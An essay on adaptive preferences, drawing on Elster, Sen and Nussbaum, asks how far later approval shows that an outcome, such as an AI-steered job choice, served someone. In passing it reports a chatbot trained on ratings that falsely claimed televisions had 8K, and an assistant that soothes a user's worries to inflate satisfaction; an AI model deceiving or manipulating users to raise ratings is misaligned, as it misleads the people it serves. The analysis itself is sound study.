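# Adaptive preferences and what later satisfaction shows about an outcome

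## What later approval is supposed to show, and how adaptation weakens it

An adaptive preference is one that a person holds because of what was available or what happened, not because of the merits of the options. The philosopher Jon Elster and the economist Amartya Sen both wrote about adaptive preferences in the 1980s, and the problem has complicated attempts to measure welfare ever since. Doctors, governments and, more recently, AI developers ask people how things turned out for them. The answers record later approval, or the lack of it, meaning a person's judgment of an outcome after living with it. If the outcome itself can produce the approval, the approval is weaker evidence that the outcome was good.

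*Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, cites a 2025 finding by Luettgau and colleagues that people report following an AI's advice on careers, health and relationships after 20-minute conversations. Suppose Ruth, who is leaving her job at a bookshop, asks an AI assistant to help her choose between offers from a secondary school and an insurance company. She has done neither kind of work. The assistant favours the insurer. It puts the salary first, says little about the commute and comes back to the pension whenever she hesitates. She takes the insurance job, and a year later she says it was the right one. Her verdict is surely some evidence that the job was right for her, but it is hard to say how much.

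### Why developers want later judgments

Developers commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. People usually give these ratings at the end of a conversation, before they have seen the results of the advice. Ruth would have rated the conversation on the evening she was choosing, without having worked at the insurer.

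Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this timing rewards an assistant for raising false hopes, since a user who expects good things rates the conversation well. They trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings from simulated customers. Satisfaction rose during training, but the value customers got from their purchases fell below zero, on a scale where −1 meant buying a product without the one feature the customer needed. In one exchange, the trained model told a customer looking for an 8K television that two of the sets on offer had 8K resolution, when none did.

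Mood is no better a guide than expectation. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), people talked with AI systems over a month. A relationship-seeking system raised users' mood about 2.5 percentage points more than a relationship-avoiding one, but the effect shrank from session to session, and psychosocial health did not improve.

So it makes sense to wait for the consequences before asking, and Liang and colleagues go on to train on judgments that follow simulated consequences. Their definition of the user's utility shows what this remedy takes for granted. Leaving out some notation, it is

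U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ)

where sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is what the user does, r is how good that is for the user, γ discounts later times, and θ stands for the user's preferences. The θ has no time subscript. One set of preferences scores the first day and the last, so the only thing the passage of time can add is information.

That is reasonable for a television, because someone who needed 8K in March still needs it in April. It is much less reasonable for a job that takes up most of a person's waking hours for a year. If the job has changed what Ruth wants, her later judgment reflects both new information and changed preferences, and we can't separate the two from the judgment alone.

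### Four causes of later approval

Ruth's approval could have any of four causes, and several may be at work together.

One is discovery, where she comes to approve because she has learned more about the job from experience. She had assumed that insurance work was solitary, but she spends most of the day talking to claimants, and she has always wanted to work with people. Her preferences have not changed, and if she had known this a year ago, she would have picked the insurer without any steering. In this case her later judgment deserves more weight than her earlier one, although she still knows no more about the school than she did before.

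Another is hedonic adaptation, the fading of the pleasure or distress that a change in circumstances first caused. In the first weeks Ruth came home exhausted and dreaded Mondays. By winter she no longer noticed, though the work was the same. Research on job changers has mostly measured how the pleasure fades. *A Study of New Labor Market Entrants' Job Satisfaction Trajectories* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used long-running British and Australian household surveys to follow people through their first several jobs. Satisfaction jumped with each move, by more each time, but returned to its old level within a year or two. An analysis of German panel data on the LSE blog found even faster fading. Within a year of a job change, life satisfaction had returned to its starting level and most of the gain in job satisfaction had gone. So after a year, Ruth's general contentment would probably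 be close to its usual level in either job.

Her preferences may also have changed. The school has filled its post, and Ruth now thinks of teaching as work for martyrs. Elster calls this sour grapes, after the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He thought it happens unconsciously, to ease the discomfort of wanting what one can't have, as Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Or Ruth may have reached the same verdict through resignation, which means lowering what one hopes for or feels entitled to under lasting deprivation. After ten years of insecure contracts, a job that pays on time may seem right to her because she has stopped expecting more from work.

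Other changes of preference look healthier. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, give the example of a car crash that leaves someone with permanent motor deficits. Friendships and social life can then come to matter more for that person's quality of life than physical functioning. Ruth might likewise come to care more about free evenings than about a sense of mission. Whether that is an adaptive preference depends on why her priorities changed. She may have learned what free evenings are worth, or she may value them because they are what the insurer had to offer, and she may be unable to tell which.

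The remaining cause is scale recalibration, a change in what a person means by a rating, so that the same number describes a different state. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a patient who rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the agony of renal colic, and afterwards rates the same back pain at 3. Ruth could give her job a 6 in the second month, hear a friend describe night shifts in a warehouse, and give it an 8 in the twelfth, even though her working days had not improved. The meaning of a word can change too, so "right" may have meant "the best of my options" when she started and "no disaster" when she answered. Recalibration can also make a success look like a failure. In a 1979 study that Vanier and colleagues recount, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course intended to make them less so, yet told interviewers that the course had done them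 good. The researchers' explanation was that the course had changed the participants' standard for what counts as dogmatic.

Hedonic adaptation and preference change make a real difference to Ruth's life, because she suffers less or wants something different. Recalibration changes only her report. Through discovery, she learns facts about the job that were true all along, and her report becomes more accurate. According to *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic*, the US National Research Council similarly distinguishes between true change from adapting to new circumstances and measurement error from recalibration.

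That line works for a survey of how people are doing. It helps less in judging the assistant, because Ruth's mood may have really improved for reasons unrelated to the choice the assistant pushed.

### What it means for an outcome to serve someone

The assistant's steering served Ruth if the insurance job was better for her than the school job would have been. Philosophers disagree about what makes something better for a person, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts their answers into hedonist, desire and objective-list theories. Adaptation weakens the evidence from her later approval in a different way under each theory.

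A hedonist measures well-being by the balance of pleasure over pain, so the job served Ruth if it gave her a better balance than the school would have. If Ruth has adapted and feels content, she is well off to that extent, however the contentment came about. But her contentment doesn't show that she is better off than she would have been at the school. If people return to their usual level of happiness in most jobs, she might have reported the same contentment there. Her verdict may also leave out the months when she dreaded Mondays, which a hedonist has to count.

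According to desire theories, a person does well by getting what she wants, and adaptation raises the question of when she must want it. If the theory simply adds up satisfied desires, the assistant could benefit Ruth by giving her a new desire and satisfying it. An example from Derek Parfit, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, makes this hard to accept. A drug gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving for itself every morning, and the supply is free and endless. Taking the drug would add a satisfied desire to every day of one's life, but that seems to be no reason to start.

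A more careful version counts what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts about her options. On that version, Ruth's approval is good evidence only to the extent that she knows both jobs. The same encyclopedia article describes an orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age. When he is offered work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of either job. Unlike him, Ruth has left the setting she started in, but she knows as little about the school as he does about those jobs.

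On an objective-list theory, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person even if she neither wants nor enjoys them, and the job served Ruth if it brought her more of them. Her later approval is indirect evidence that it did, as long as having these goods tends to make people approve. Adaptation weakens this evidence because Ruth might come to approve of the job even if she lost most of her friends because of it. Some philosophers prefer a hybrid theory, on which these goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them. Approval then matters more, since Ruth would get no benefit if she hated every hour of the job, but she could still be content without having the goods.

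Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad from another, and that this holds across the most widely defended accounts of well-being. Once an experience has transformed someone, what she has come to want may be better for her now than the alternative, even if her earlier self would have done better to go through a different experience. Ruth might be foolish to leave for a school today, but she might still have been better off choosing one a year ago. "It was the right one" may therefore be a sound reason to stay but little evidence that the assistant advised her well.

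### How much one approval is worth

Likelihood ratios can quantify the loss of evidence. The ratio is the probability of a judgment if the outcome served the person, divided by its probability if the outcome did not. To update the odds that the outcome served the person after hearing the judgment, one multiplies the earlier odds by this ratio.

Suppose that, before any adaptation, 80% of well-served people and 20% of badly served people would approve of what happened to them. The likelihood ratio of an approval is then 80/20, or 4. Someone who thought the assistant was equally likely to have served Ruth well or badly should, after learning that she approves, move to odds of 4 to 1 that it served her well, a probability of 80%.

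Now suppose that, in both groups, half of the people who would have disapproved come to approve. Disapproval falls from 20% to 10% among the well served, so 90% approve, and from 80% to 40% among the badly served, so 60% approve. The ratio of the approval rates is now 90/60, or 1.5, so approval raises a 50% probability that someone was well served to only 60%. The result is the same whether people came to approve through hedonic adaptation, a change of preference or recalibration, provided the rate was the same in both groups.

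Disapproval holds up much better. It now comes from 10% of the well served and 40% of the badly served, so it favours "badly served" by 4 to 1, just as it did when the figures were 20% and 80%. The algebra shows why. Write p and q for the shares of well-served and badly served people who would approve before adaptation, and a for the share of disapprovers who come round. Then

approval ratio, in favour of "well served" = [p + a(1 − p)] / [q + a(1 − q)]

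disapproval ratio, in favour of "badly served" = [(1 − a)(1 − q)] / [(1 − a)(1 − p)] = (1 − q) / (1 − p)

As a grows, the approval ratio falls towards 1, where approval carries no information. The term a cancels out of the disapproval ratio, so although adaptation makes regret rarer, each instance of regret is as strong evidence as before.

A developer who watches only the approval rate could mistake adaptation for better service. If the assistant serves half of its users well and half badly, adaptation alone raises the share who approve a year later from 50% to 75%. Prior confidence can also hide how little an approval shows. If approval is 1.5 times as likely after good service as after bad, someone who already put the chance of good service at 75% would raise it only to 82% on hearing Ruth's approval.

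Regret stays equally strong as evidence only if disapprovers in both groups come round at the same rate. If only the badly served adapt, and half of their disapprovers come round as before, they disapprove 40% of the time. The well served still disapprove 20% of the time, so the disapproval ratio drops to 2. If three-quarters of the badly served disapprovers come round, both groups disapprove equally often, and neither approval nor disapproval is evidence of how well someone was served.

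| Who comes round | Well served who approve | Badly served who approve | Approval ratio | Even odds after an approval | Disapproval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 4 |
| Half of disapprovers in both groups | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 60% | 4 |
| Half of badly served disapprovers only | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% | 2 |
| Three-quarters of badly served disapprovers only | 80% | 80% | 1 | 50% | 1 |

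These rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Robeyns cites the development researcher David Clark's view that the evidence gives only limited support to claims of widespread adaptation among the poor.

*When is the grass greener on the other side?* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used 18 years of the British Household Panel Survey to compare people who moved up the occupational ladder with people who moved down. Upward movers were back at their usual job satisfaction by the third year. Downward movers were still below theirs after four years, by roughly a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. This is mildly reassuring about whether people would report regret, since those who moved down kept reporting lower satisfaction. But the effect varied with personality. Four years after a downward move, the most neurotic fifth of people were 0.6 points below their usual level, while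 the least neurotic fifth were back at theirs, so approval from a less neurotic person may be weaker evidence that the outcome was good. The study also followed people only while they stayed in the new occupation. The unhappiest may well have left, in which case the figures understate how bad a downward move is.

An assistant that stays in touch with its users can affect these rates. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman called Alice who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant is rewarded in training for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied with a way of eating that might have horrified her at the start. Ruth's assistant could soothe her doubts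 about the insurer in the same way, over many conversations. If it does the most soothing with the users who complain most, a larger share of the badly served than of the well served will come to approve, and both approval and regret will lose their value as evidence.

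## Elster on sour grapes: preferences caused by what is available

People often come to approve of an outcome without an assistant or anyone else soothing them into it. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fable of the fox and the grapes to question utilitarianism, which judges a policy by the total welfare it produces. Many modern utilitarians measure welfare by how far people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the fox from the grapes does not reduce his welfare, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he would never get them. Elster asks why we should judge a choice by how well it satisfies people's wants if those wants may already reflect which options were open.

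If the fox's indifference to the grapes justified excluding him from them, the exclusion would be justified by an attitude it had caused. In his preface to the 2016 edition, the philosopher Richard Holton distinguishes two problems for the utilitarian. The first is that if people adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the utilitarian would have no reason to choose one over another. The second is that even a fox who has adapted would have done better with the grapes. Unlimited adaptation would also mean that later approval was no evidence that an outcome was good, since people would approve of any outcome.

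### Other reasons for wanting what one has

Someone can be content with what is available for reasons unrelated to sour grapes. Elster had published a slightly different version of his argument a year earlier, in *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants* (1982). In much of that essay, he distinguishes sour grapes from similar processes.

The most important of these is learning. Elster imagines a farm labourer who earns less than a factory worker but prefers to stay in the country. On the standard view, moving him to the city would reduce his welfare. Sen had pointed out that people's tastes about where to live usually come from past experience, so the labourer's reluctance may not last. If he moves and comes to prefer the city, he may have learned what city life has to offer, or he may just have got used to it and resigned himself. To distinguish the two, Elster asks what would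 happen if the labourer moved back. If he had learned something, he would keep that knowledge and still prefer the city, but if he had only got used to the city, he would get used to the farm again.

This is an early form of exit test, in which someone leaves an outcome and we see whether their approval of it lasts. Elster admits that the test can mislead, because an addiction also survives a return to old circumstances, and people can lose a preference that they gained by learning. But where learning did cause the change, he gives the later preference more weight, because the labourer now knows both lives. The labourer's approval is then evidence that the move served him. Ruth, who has never taught, does not meet this standard. Elster also sees a drawback in making everyone try everything. People who had spent every second year of childhood in the country would choose between country and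 city with more information, but he thinks they would have less character.

People may also want what is available because they restricted their own options to it, which Elster calls precommitment. Some couples marry to make it harder to leave each other on a whim. They created the barrier because they already wanted to stay together, so their contentment within the marriage is no sign of adaptation. Other couples refuse to marry, to be certain that their love doesn't depend on a lack of alternatives. If Ruth had signed a five-year contract because she already wanted insurance work, her approval a year later would be less suspect. It might still have become adaptive during that year, since Elster warns that a barrier can come to sustain the preference that led someone to build it.

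Elster also discusses manipulation, quoting the political theorist Steven Lukes, who suggests that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster doubts that rulers can usually do this on purpose. Drawing on the historian Paul Veyne's work on classical antiquity, he argues that subjects glorify their rulers because they would find constant frustration unbearable. The rulers benefit from this contentment, but their benefit doesn't explain it. Approval produced by manipulation reflects the manipulator's aims and skill, whereas sour grapes can occur without a manipulator. Both may have affected Ruth, since the assistant steered her before she chose, and afterwards she may have soured on teaching without any prompting. Even if the assistant's advice had been completely neutral, her later approval could have been adaptive.

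Elster does not object to character planning, his term for deliberately fitting one's desires to one's circumstances, as the Stoics and Buddhists recommended. Someone who sees that she is frustrated, understands why and sets out to change her wants is acting on a desire about her own desires. In the fox's case, a drive to reduce frustration changes his wants without his knowledge. The two processes also tend to have different results. A man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, or he can cultivate the good points of the woman who accepted him. Sour grapes usually takes the first form and often goes further than necessary.

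Character planning makes approval more autonomous, but I don't see how it makes the approval better evidence about the outcome, because the planner would have cultivated an appreciation for the good points of whatever she got. If Ruth set out to love insurance because it was her job, she could have done the same with teaching.

People may also change their beliefs instead of their desires. In La Fontaine's French version of the fable, the fox mistakenly thinks that the grapes are too green. Elster's example is a man who misses a promotion. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is wishful thinking, or that the top job isn't worth having, which is sour grapes. The difference matters when checking whether someone's approval rests on a mistake. If Ruth, who once wanted to teach, approves of her current job because she thinks that teachers earn half of what they do, a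 pay scale will show that she is wrong, but no document could show that she is wrong to have lost interest in teaching.

People can also want an option less because it is available. Elster describes someone who prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. Such counteradaptive preferences make regret weaker evidence of a bad outcome, just as adaptive preferences make approval weaker evidence of a good one. Suppose again that 80% of well-served people and 20% of badly served people would approve, but that half of these approvers in each group turn against whatever they have. Disapproval then comes from 60% of the well served and 90% of the badly served, so it favours "badly served" by only 1.5 to 1, instead of 4 to 1. Approval comes from 40% and 10%, so it still favours "well served" by 4 to 1.

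### Tests for an autonomous preference

Elster objects that adaptive preferences are not autonomous, meaning that in some important sense they are not the person's own. He admits that he can't define autonomy, but he offers tests that can rule out adaptation or at least show that it is less likely.

One test is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If I want to do something, am free to do it or not, and know this, Elster concludes that necessity can't have shaped my want. The test grew out of an argument about freedom, in which Isaiah Berlin had objected that if freedom meant being able to do what one wants, a ruler could make people free by conditioning them to want less. Elster's remedy is to measure freedom by counting the things a person wants to do and is free both to do and not to do. He grants that other disreputable processes could still have shaped a want that passes the test.

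Ruth can resign from the insurer, but that doesn't settle the matter, because her verdict compares the insurer with the school, and the school has no job for her. She could pass only if both jobs were open to her. Even then there would be some doubt, because a want that formed while an option was closed might persist after it opened. Elster expects that when a person's options change, she either readapts to the new range or is released from adaptation altogether. It seems just as possible that she would stay as she was out of habit.

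Wanting things that one can't have is a weaker sign of autonomy. The more someone's wants go beyond what is available, the less likely it is that availability shaped them. Elster thinks we may suspect adaptation when someone considers the best available option the best of all. Ruth's claim that insurance is better than teaching would be more persuasive if she added that she would much rather be a translator than if she said that no job anywhere could suit her better.

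Some people do prefer what they have to everything else because they have deliberately planned their characters. For such cases Elster tentatively proposes a further condition. Let S₁ and S₂ be two sets of available options. Write x P₁ y if the person strictly prefers x to y when the options are S₁, and use P₂ in the same way for S₂. Her preferences meet the condition only if

there are no x and y such that x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

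When the options change, Elster allows a preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference, but he doesn't allow a strict preference to reverse. If the fox preferred raspberries to strawberries before he gave up on the grapes, he shouldn't prefer strawberries afterwards. In Elster's grimmer example, a free civilian would rather be a civilian than a concentration camp prisoner, and would rather be a prisoner than a guard. Inside the camp, where he can no longer be a civilian, he comes to prefer being a guard to being a civilian, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between being a civilian and being a prisoner, and still ranked both above being a guard, Elster would have seen a truly Stoic mastery of self.

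The condition needs care because learning can also reverse a preference, and Elster welcomes changes that come from learning. It is most useful when the person has learned nothing new about the options. Being unable to reach grapes teaches the fox nothing about berries. Similarly, if a year of insurance claims reversed Ruth's ranking of village schools and city schools, learning would be an unlikely explanation.

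### The Industrial Revolution

Elster applies his argument to an old debate among historians about what happened to the welfare of the British population between 1750 and 1850. Historians look at wages, mortality, illness and employment. Elster adds that anyone who cares about welfare should also ask what people wanted, since their wants may have risen faster than their means.

Elster compares a pre-industrial society, x, with an industrial one, y, and a possible society, z, in which the benefits of industry are greater or reach more people. The numbers below, invented to fit his assumptions, are the total satisfaction in each society, depending on which wants people have.

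| | Pre-industrial society (x) | Industrial society (y) | More benefits from industry (z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pre-industrial wants | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| With industrial wants | 3 | 8 | 12 |

In Elster's example, people before industrialisation live in the society that suits them best, x, with a satisfaction of 10. Industrialisation changes their wants, so that they now prefer the industrial society, y, to x by 8 to 3, and would like a third society, z, even more. Their satisfaction has still fallen from 10 to 8. In Elster's words, "We were happier before we got these fancy new things", although they would now be miserable without them.

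A utilitarian who uses only people's rankings can't choose between x and y, because people prefer whichever of the two societies they live in. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction has to prefer x. Elster rejects that answer because he thinks that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction, and that we don't want to solve social problems with vast doses of tranquillisers.

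Later approval has the same defect as the rankings. The same people would favour the village before the change and the factory town after it, so we couldn't tell from their approval which society served them better.

Elster nevertheless believes that the new wants show a release from adaptation, because what people now want most, z, is out of reach. That is a good reason to take their wish for z seriously, but a weaker one to trust their preference for industrial life (y) over pre-industrial life (x). They can't return to pre-industrial society, so that preference fails the test of freedom to do otherwise. It also reverses their earlier strict preference, though Elster doesn't rely on the no-reversal condition here and expects it to have little use because few people consciously plan their characters. The industrial workers could therefore have autonomous ambitions for the future and still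 have an adaptive view of what they left behind.

A utilitarian can also question the frustration itself. *The American Soldier*, a large study of US troops published in 1949, found more frustration about promotion in the services where soldiers had better chances of it. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes raised by frequent promotions. Elster suggests that frequent promotions may instead have released soldiers from sour grapes, so that they began to want promotions they had previously written off. If Merton's explanation also fits the Industrial Revolution, a utilitarian can dismiss the frustration as the product of false expectations, and argue that people with accurate expectations would not have been worse off in y than in x. Elster answers that even a modest and accurately known chance of getting ahead can make people acutely dissatisfied. But he isn't fully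 confident in this reply, and he concedes that it leaves a gap in his argument.

### Whether adaptation can be reasonable

Elster's critics mostly argue that a sensible person can have adaptive preferences and act on them. They could be right about this even if later approval is not good evidence about the outcome.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees with Elster that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy, but thinks Elster never explains why. Elster treats autonomous desires as the desires left after we remove those with a defective origin. But we already need to know what autonomy is to know which origins are defective.

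Colburn also argues that Elster has no sound way to separate sour grapes from character planning. Both have causes, so that can't be the difference. Being unconscious can't be what makes sour grapes bad, since hunger and the wish for sleep also arise without a conscious decision. Character planning is guided by a person's desires about her own desires, but that doesn't make it safe. In an example Colburn takes from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, a wife doesn't want to wash the dishes but wants to be rid of such disobedient wants. Her desire to be obedient may itself result from brainwashing or from having few other options.

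Colburn's own explanation is covert influence. A preference is covertly influenced if its explanation has to stay hidden from the person, because it would stop being the explanation if she knew about it. He borrows the case of a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. The audience want ice cream at the interval and think they want it for its merits. If they find out about the adverts, they must either find independent reasons for wanting ice cream or disown the desire. Similarly, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for the belief is that he can't reach them.

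Colburn's account gives us a way to question an approval. We could tell Ruth that she may have lost interest in teaching because the school had filled its post. If she then withdraws her verdict, it was weak evidence to begin with. If she replies that she has found out how much she enjoys talking to claimants, she has given a reason that other people can assess. That reason is evidence that the insurance job suits her, but not evidence about how the school would have suited her, and she may have made it up on the spot. Colburn's account can therefore make some approvals usable as evidence by bringing out the reasons behind them, but it can't show how the outcome compares with the alternative that was unavailable.

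Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn hasn't shown anything wrong with preferences formed in this way. Bruckner had already defended adaptive preferences with a different test, which Breakey describes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010). Under this test, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. She must be able to keep the preference autonomously, however she first acquired it. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her into relentless tennis practice as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her talent. Amy is now an adult, free of her parents, and she loves the game, so forbidding her to play would do her real harm.

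This seems right about how Amy should spend her weekends and how others should treat her, but it doesn't show that her childhood was good for her. If her parents had forced her to practise the violin instead, she might now love the violin and endorse that on reflection. Either way, she would be reflecting with the values her upbringing gave her. Bruckner's test shows that later approval can be reasonable, and can be a reason to respect what someone now wants, but it doesn't make the approval good evidence about the outcome that produced it.

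Sandven (1999), in *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, denies any basic conflict between adjusting one's desires to what one can achieve and being autonomous and rational. Sandven argues that Elster sees a conflict only because he starts from a defective conception of human experience and rationality, which Sandven also finds in rational choice theory more generally. Elster could answer that he accepts deliberate adjustment, which would leave the two disagreeing about the ordinary, unplanned kind. But even if Sandven is right that unplanned adjustment can be perfectly rational, a rational person who adjusts to whichever job she has will approve of either one, so her rationality doesn't help us find out which job was better for her.

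Breakey gives the most detailed defence of wanting only what one can have. He calls the process Hellenistic adaptation because he finds the idea behind it in both the Stoics and the Epicureans. A person gives up a desire because, in her situation, holding it makes her unhappy. Unlike someone who is resigned, she still thinks that her happiness matters. An unattainable desire leads to disappointment, and to fear while the outcome depends on luck. The wanting can also be unpleasant in itself, and pursuing the desire takes time and effort from other aims. The Stoic Epictetus added that anyone who can grant or withhold what you want is your master. Breakey also thinks that Elster requires too much for a change of desire to count as deliberate. A person who burns old photographs or tells herself to grow up is already shaping her own aims, even without a Stoic's training.

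Breakey uses "sour grapes" more narrowly than Elster does, for a mistake in reasoning. It is reasonable to think "I would be happier if I stopped wanting this", but the fox goes on to conclude that the grapes are not worth wanting, which doesn't follow. By this distinction, Ruth may be wise to stop longing for a teaching job that she can't get, and she may be happier for it. But if she also says that teaching would have been worse for her, she needs other evidence, because her success in giving up the wish doesn't show that.

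Elster makes a similar distinction in politics. An adaptive preference can give a person good reasons to consent or refuse when the decision is about her own life, but it is a poor guide to which opportunities other people should have. Ruth could reasonably turn down a transfer to a school today. But her approval would be a poor reason for the assistant's developer to steer the next bookseller towards insurance. Ruth may have stopped wanting to teach only because no school place was available to her, and the next bookseller might still have one on offer.

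## Sen and Nussbaum on deprivation, and their critics

Elster's fox wanted the grapes before he gave up on them, but many people in bad conditions have never wanted anything better, because they and everyone they know grew up in those conditions. A woman who has eaten last in her household since childhood may say that she eats well enough. She has no abandoned desire in her past, and Elster's check for reversed preferences would not reveal a problem either.

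Sen's work on poverty discusses deprived people who say they are content. He is less interested in how their contentment arose than in the gap between what they say about their lives and how they live. Their contentment is resignation rather than sour grapes, and it can start so early that they never form the hopes they would otherwise have had.

### Why Sen rejects happiness and desire as measures

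Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, asks whether economists can use utility to measure how well people live. Economists have used the word "utility" for pleasure, for the fulfilment of desires and for whatever people choose. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable but thinks other things count too. He gives the example of a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but satisfied with his lot because of religion or political propaganda. Sen can't believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. A convinced hedonist could believe that, and might add that illness and overwork usually hurt, so few real people in that position are as happy as the man in Sen's example.

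Even someone who leaves that dispute open should be careful with satisfaction ratings, because being satisfied with something is different from preferring it. Sen imagines a person whose tastes stay the same over two periods but who gets less utility from everything in the second. If she has a bundle of goods A in the first period and B in the second, her utilities may come in this order:

U₁(B) > U₁(A) > U₂(B) > U₂(A)

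She prefers B to A in both periods, so by her own ranking the move from A to B is an improvement. But she got more utility from A in the first period than she gets from B now.

Adaptation to hardship can do the opposite. Suppose a woman, before her family loses its land, would rate life with it at 6 out of 10 and life without it at 3. Ten years after the loss, she has learned to enjoy small things and would rate the two lives at 9 and 7. Her rating of the life she actually has rises from 6 to 7, although she would choose to have the land both before and after the loss. Researchers who ask only how satisfied she is may conclude that losing the land did her good. They could avoid this mistake by asking which life she would rather have.

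That question fails when hardship has also changed what people want. Sen argues that people whom society treats badly often lack the courage to desire what better-off people take for granted. They may still value those things but have lost hope of getting them. If we measured well-being by how fully people's desires are met, a labourer who wants little and gets all of it would rank above a landlord who wants a great deal and gets most of it. Sen concedes that desires are some evidence of what people value, but he objects that comparing people's welfare by their desires makes the deprived look better off than they are. Asking more people wouldn't help, because errors in the same direction don't average out.

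The problem also arises within families. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, discusses the observation that a typical rural Indian woman would find a question about her personal welfare unintelligible, or answer it by describing how her family was doing. Some researchers had concluded that the idea of personal welfare doesn't apply in such societies. Sen replies that undernourishment harms a woman whether or not she thinks of her interests as separate from her family's. Her attitude may help keep her undernourished, because severe inequalities often survive by "making allies out of the deprived".

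Sen also distinguishes a person's well-being from her success in pursuing her goals, which may include other people's good. A mother who gives her children the best food may be doing what she wants, and for good reasons. Her approval is sincere, and nothing need have distorted it. But she is judging how the children are faring, so her approval tells us little about whether she eats enough herself.

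Sen looks at what people are able to do and be, rather than at their utility. He calls living conditions such as being well nourished or taking part in the life of the community "functionings", and the ability to achieve them "capabilities". Income is no substitute for either. In Sen's example, the richer of two poor people buys more food but is more undernourished than the other, because of a parasitic disease and a faster metabolism.

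Researchers can measure many functionings without asking people how satisfied they are. Sen uses population counts from the 1980s, when there were about 106 women for every 100 men in Europe and North America but only 93 in India. With the average African ratio, India would have had about 30 million more women. These figures are evidence of neglect even if most Indian women were content with how their families treated them. They also show a limit of any survey of later approval, which can't include people who died from the conditions being studied.

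### The widows of Bengal

Sen's best-known evidence that deprived people under-report their deprivation comes from a survey that the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nussbaum (2001) reports in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that 45.6% of the widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 2.5% of the widows, none of whom chose "indifferent". Yet widows tended to be especially deprived in health and nutrition, so Sen and Nussbaum take the answers as a sign that the widows had adapted to poor health.

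If they are right, complaints were as misleading as approval. In a group with equal numbers of widows and widowers, about 95% of the complaints would have come from widowers. An official who sent doctors to whoever complained would have sent nearly all of them to the healthier group. This is an extreme version of the case in which only the badly served adapt, and it makes regret useless as evidence for comparing one group with another. Regret may still be some evidence within a group, since a widow who did complain could well have been very ill.

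But the example proves less than its frequent use suggests. In Nussbaum's account, the claim that these widows were in poor health rests on what was generally true of widows, not on medical examinations of the women who answered. Widowers could remarry much more easily than widows, so the men who remained widowed may have been older or sicker than average. The widows may also have known they were ill but not said so, because they had more pressing concerns or saw no point in complaining to an official. That would be a different problem from having got used to being ill. One of the available answers was chosen by no widows, which also raises doubts about how the interviewers put the question.

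In *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (2009), Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues tested Sen's view on much larger Indian surveys. If disadvantage made people overlook illness, people with less education should report less of it, but they reported more. The contrast between widows and widowers doesn't seem to be constant. In India's 2004 National Sample Survey, reported illness was 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers.

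These results are evidence against the idea that deprivation generally stops people from complaining, but deprived people may still under-report illness to some extent. If uneducated people were three times as likely as others to be ill and only twice as likely to say so, they would report more illness than others and still understate it. Comparisons between Indian states suggest that this kind of under-reporting happens. People in Kerala report more illness than the national average, although they have long had some of the best schooling and longest lives in the country. Sen has argued that people with more education and better access to doctors notice more illness. But part of the difference is probably real, since Kerala's population is older and medical care keeps sick people alive.

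We also can't assume that widows are in worse health than widowers. Researchers using the India Human Development Survey checked which people interviewed in 2004–5 had died within seven years. Among those aged 25 to 59, the risk of death for widows relative to married women was slightly lower than the risk for widowers relative to married men. This doesn't refute Sen, because conditions in 1944 were very different. But without separate evidence about the widows' health, the Bengal figures only illustrate how resignation could mislead a survey.

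### Vasanti and Jayamma

Nussbaum's cases are more detailed, because she met the women and heard their histories. Vasanti lived in the Indian city of Ahmedabad, and her husband drank, gambled and beat her. She found the abuse painful and bad, but thought women had to put up with it. She eventually left him and returned to her family. Her brothers lent her money for a sewing machine, but she disliked depending on them, since they had wives and children and could have stopped helping at any time. The Self-Employed Women's Association, an organisation for poor working women, helped her get a loan of her own, and she paid her brothers back. She came to see the beatings as a violation of her rights only after she had left her husband.

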